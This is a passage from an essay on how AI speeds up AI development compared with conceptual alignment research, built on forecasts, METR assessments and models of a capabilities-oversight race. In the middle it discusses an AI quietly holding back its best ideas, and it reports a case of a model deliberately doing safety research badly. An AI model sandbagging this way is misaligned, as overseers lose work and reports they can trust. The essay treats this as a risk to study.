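Most published forecasts of research speedups are about AI development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, and the better software then does more research. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, which weakens the loop. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency has been doubling about every six months and has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it. If so, progress would speed up further once AI did all the research, although limited computing power and long training runs would slow it.

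Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI able to replace every human researcher would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They give a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

Davidson and Houlden arrived at 8 using estimates from five AI researchers. On average, the researchers estimated that this kind of AI would speed up overall progress 5 times, but when they estimated each source of the speedup separately, the total came to 14. Estimates built up from parts, like the theorist's week, may therefore be too high. Davidson and Houlden went below most of their own calculations because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

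Conceptual alignment research wouldn't get the same feedback loop, because a better theory of trust doesn't make the AI that found it a better researcher. Alignment theorists would still gain from each new model, but they would depend on AI developers to build it.

Forecasts about people's own work are lower. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected this multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. These figures are close to the range for the theorist's week, but they are self-reports from people who mostly do different work.

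Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the plan to automate safety research more plausible. Sceptics say that any AI able to do the research would be too dangerous to trust with it. Snider answers that Claude became a superhuman mathematician before AI could act with broad autonomy in the world, and that it worked on the proof honestly. Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had falsely said the problem was too hard.

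Such a failure would also be harder to detect than in Snider's example, where Lean could check a proof once Claude produced one. A theorist who received a new definition of trust would have no such check, so a model that held back its best ideas could provide a mediocre one without anyone noticing. The risk is real, since OpenAI has caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately doing safety research badly.

One reader objected that the proof is good news only if robust alignment is possible and about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. The reader suspects that only weak forms of alignment exist, which would fail against a superintelligent system with a strong reason to defeat them. In that case, AI research would speed up while alignment researchers looked for a robust solution that doesn't exist. The reader admits that this is an intuition and not really an argument, but every figure in this section does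 depend on the assumption that there is a solution to find.

### Keeping up with AI development

Alignment theorists need their results before someone builds the systems that require them, so the important comparison is between their speedup and that of AI development. As early as 2023, people who hoped to automate alignment research expected superintelligence to be only months or years away once AI could make that research more than three times faster.

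Suppose that at the old pace both the necessary theory and the dangerous AI system were ten years away. If alignment research becomes 1.7 times faster and AI development 1.9 times faster, the system arrives after 5.3 years and the theory after 5.9. The theory is then about seven months late, although it would have been ready on time if neither had sped up.

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio, and reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. In the ten-year example, the theory would be nine months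 early at 1.5 and more than two years late at 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. But the race depends on the full speedup of 1.9, including the part not due to AI.

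AI development may gain more from the same models than conceptual alignment research does, judging by figures from OpenAI. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to the second of OpenAI's reports titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Tasks like checking a training run, where success is fairly easy to recognise, are common in AI development and less common in conceptual alignment research.

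If AI learns to do conceptual work, it could start to speed up conceptual alignment research more than AI software research. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a hundred times as much labour makes AI software progress only about 4 times as fast, because experiments still need computing power. It could make research that needs no experiments about 16 times as fast. Alignment would get that speedup only if a company assigned the labour to it and people could judge the results.

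Giving oversight a fixed share of the labour might not be enough for it to keep up with AI capabilities in the long run. Li and colleagues model a race between capabilities and oversight, which includes alignment. For each field, they take the exponent on labour and subtract a number for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The field with the larger result eventually pulls ahead, whatever fixed share of the labour it gets. With their illustrative values, the result for capabilities is 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. If the result for oversight were 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, oversight would eventually fall further behind even with 90% of the labour.

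That conclusion is about what happens in the model as capabilities grow without limit. The share could still make a large difference over the next few years. Li and colleagues also consider a company that moves more labour away from capabilities as its AI improves. With the same values, moving 47% of its labour by the time AI is ten times as capable, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable, would turn explosive growth into steady exponential growth. They stress that these numbers are not forecasts.

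The date when a speedup begins matters as much as its size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If only a year remained, a speedup of 1.7 would yield 1.7 years of conceptual research at the old pace. If AI took over the conceptual work in the last three months and raised the speedup to 6.3 for that period, the total would be about 2.9 years.

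A pause in AI development could give theorists more time. If a company with a three-month lead over its rivals spent those three months using its models for alignment research instead of improving them, it would get about five months of work done at a speedup of 1.7, or 19 months at 6.3.
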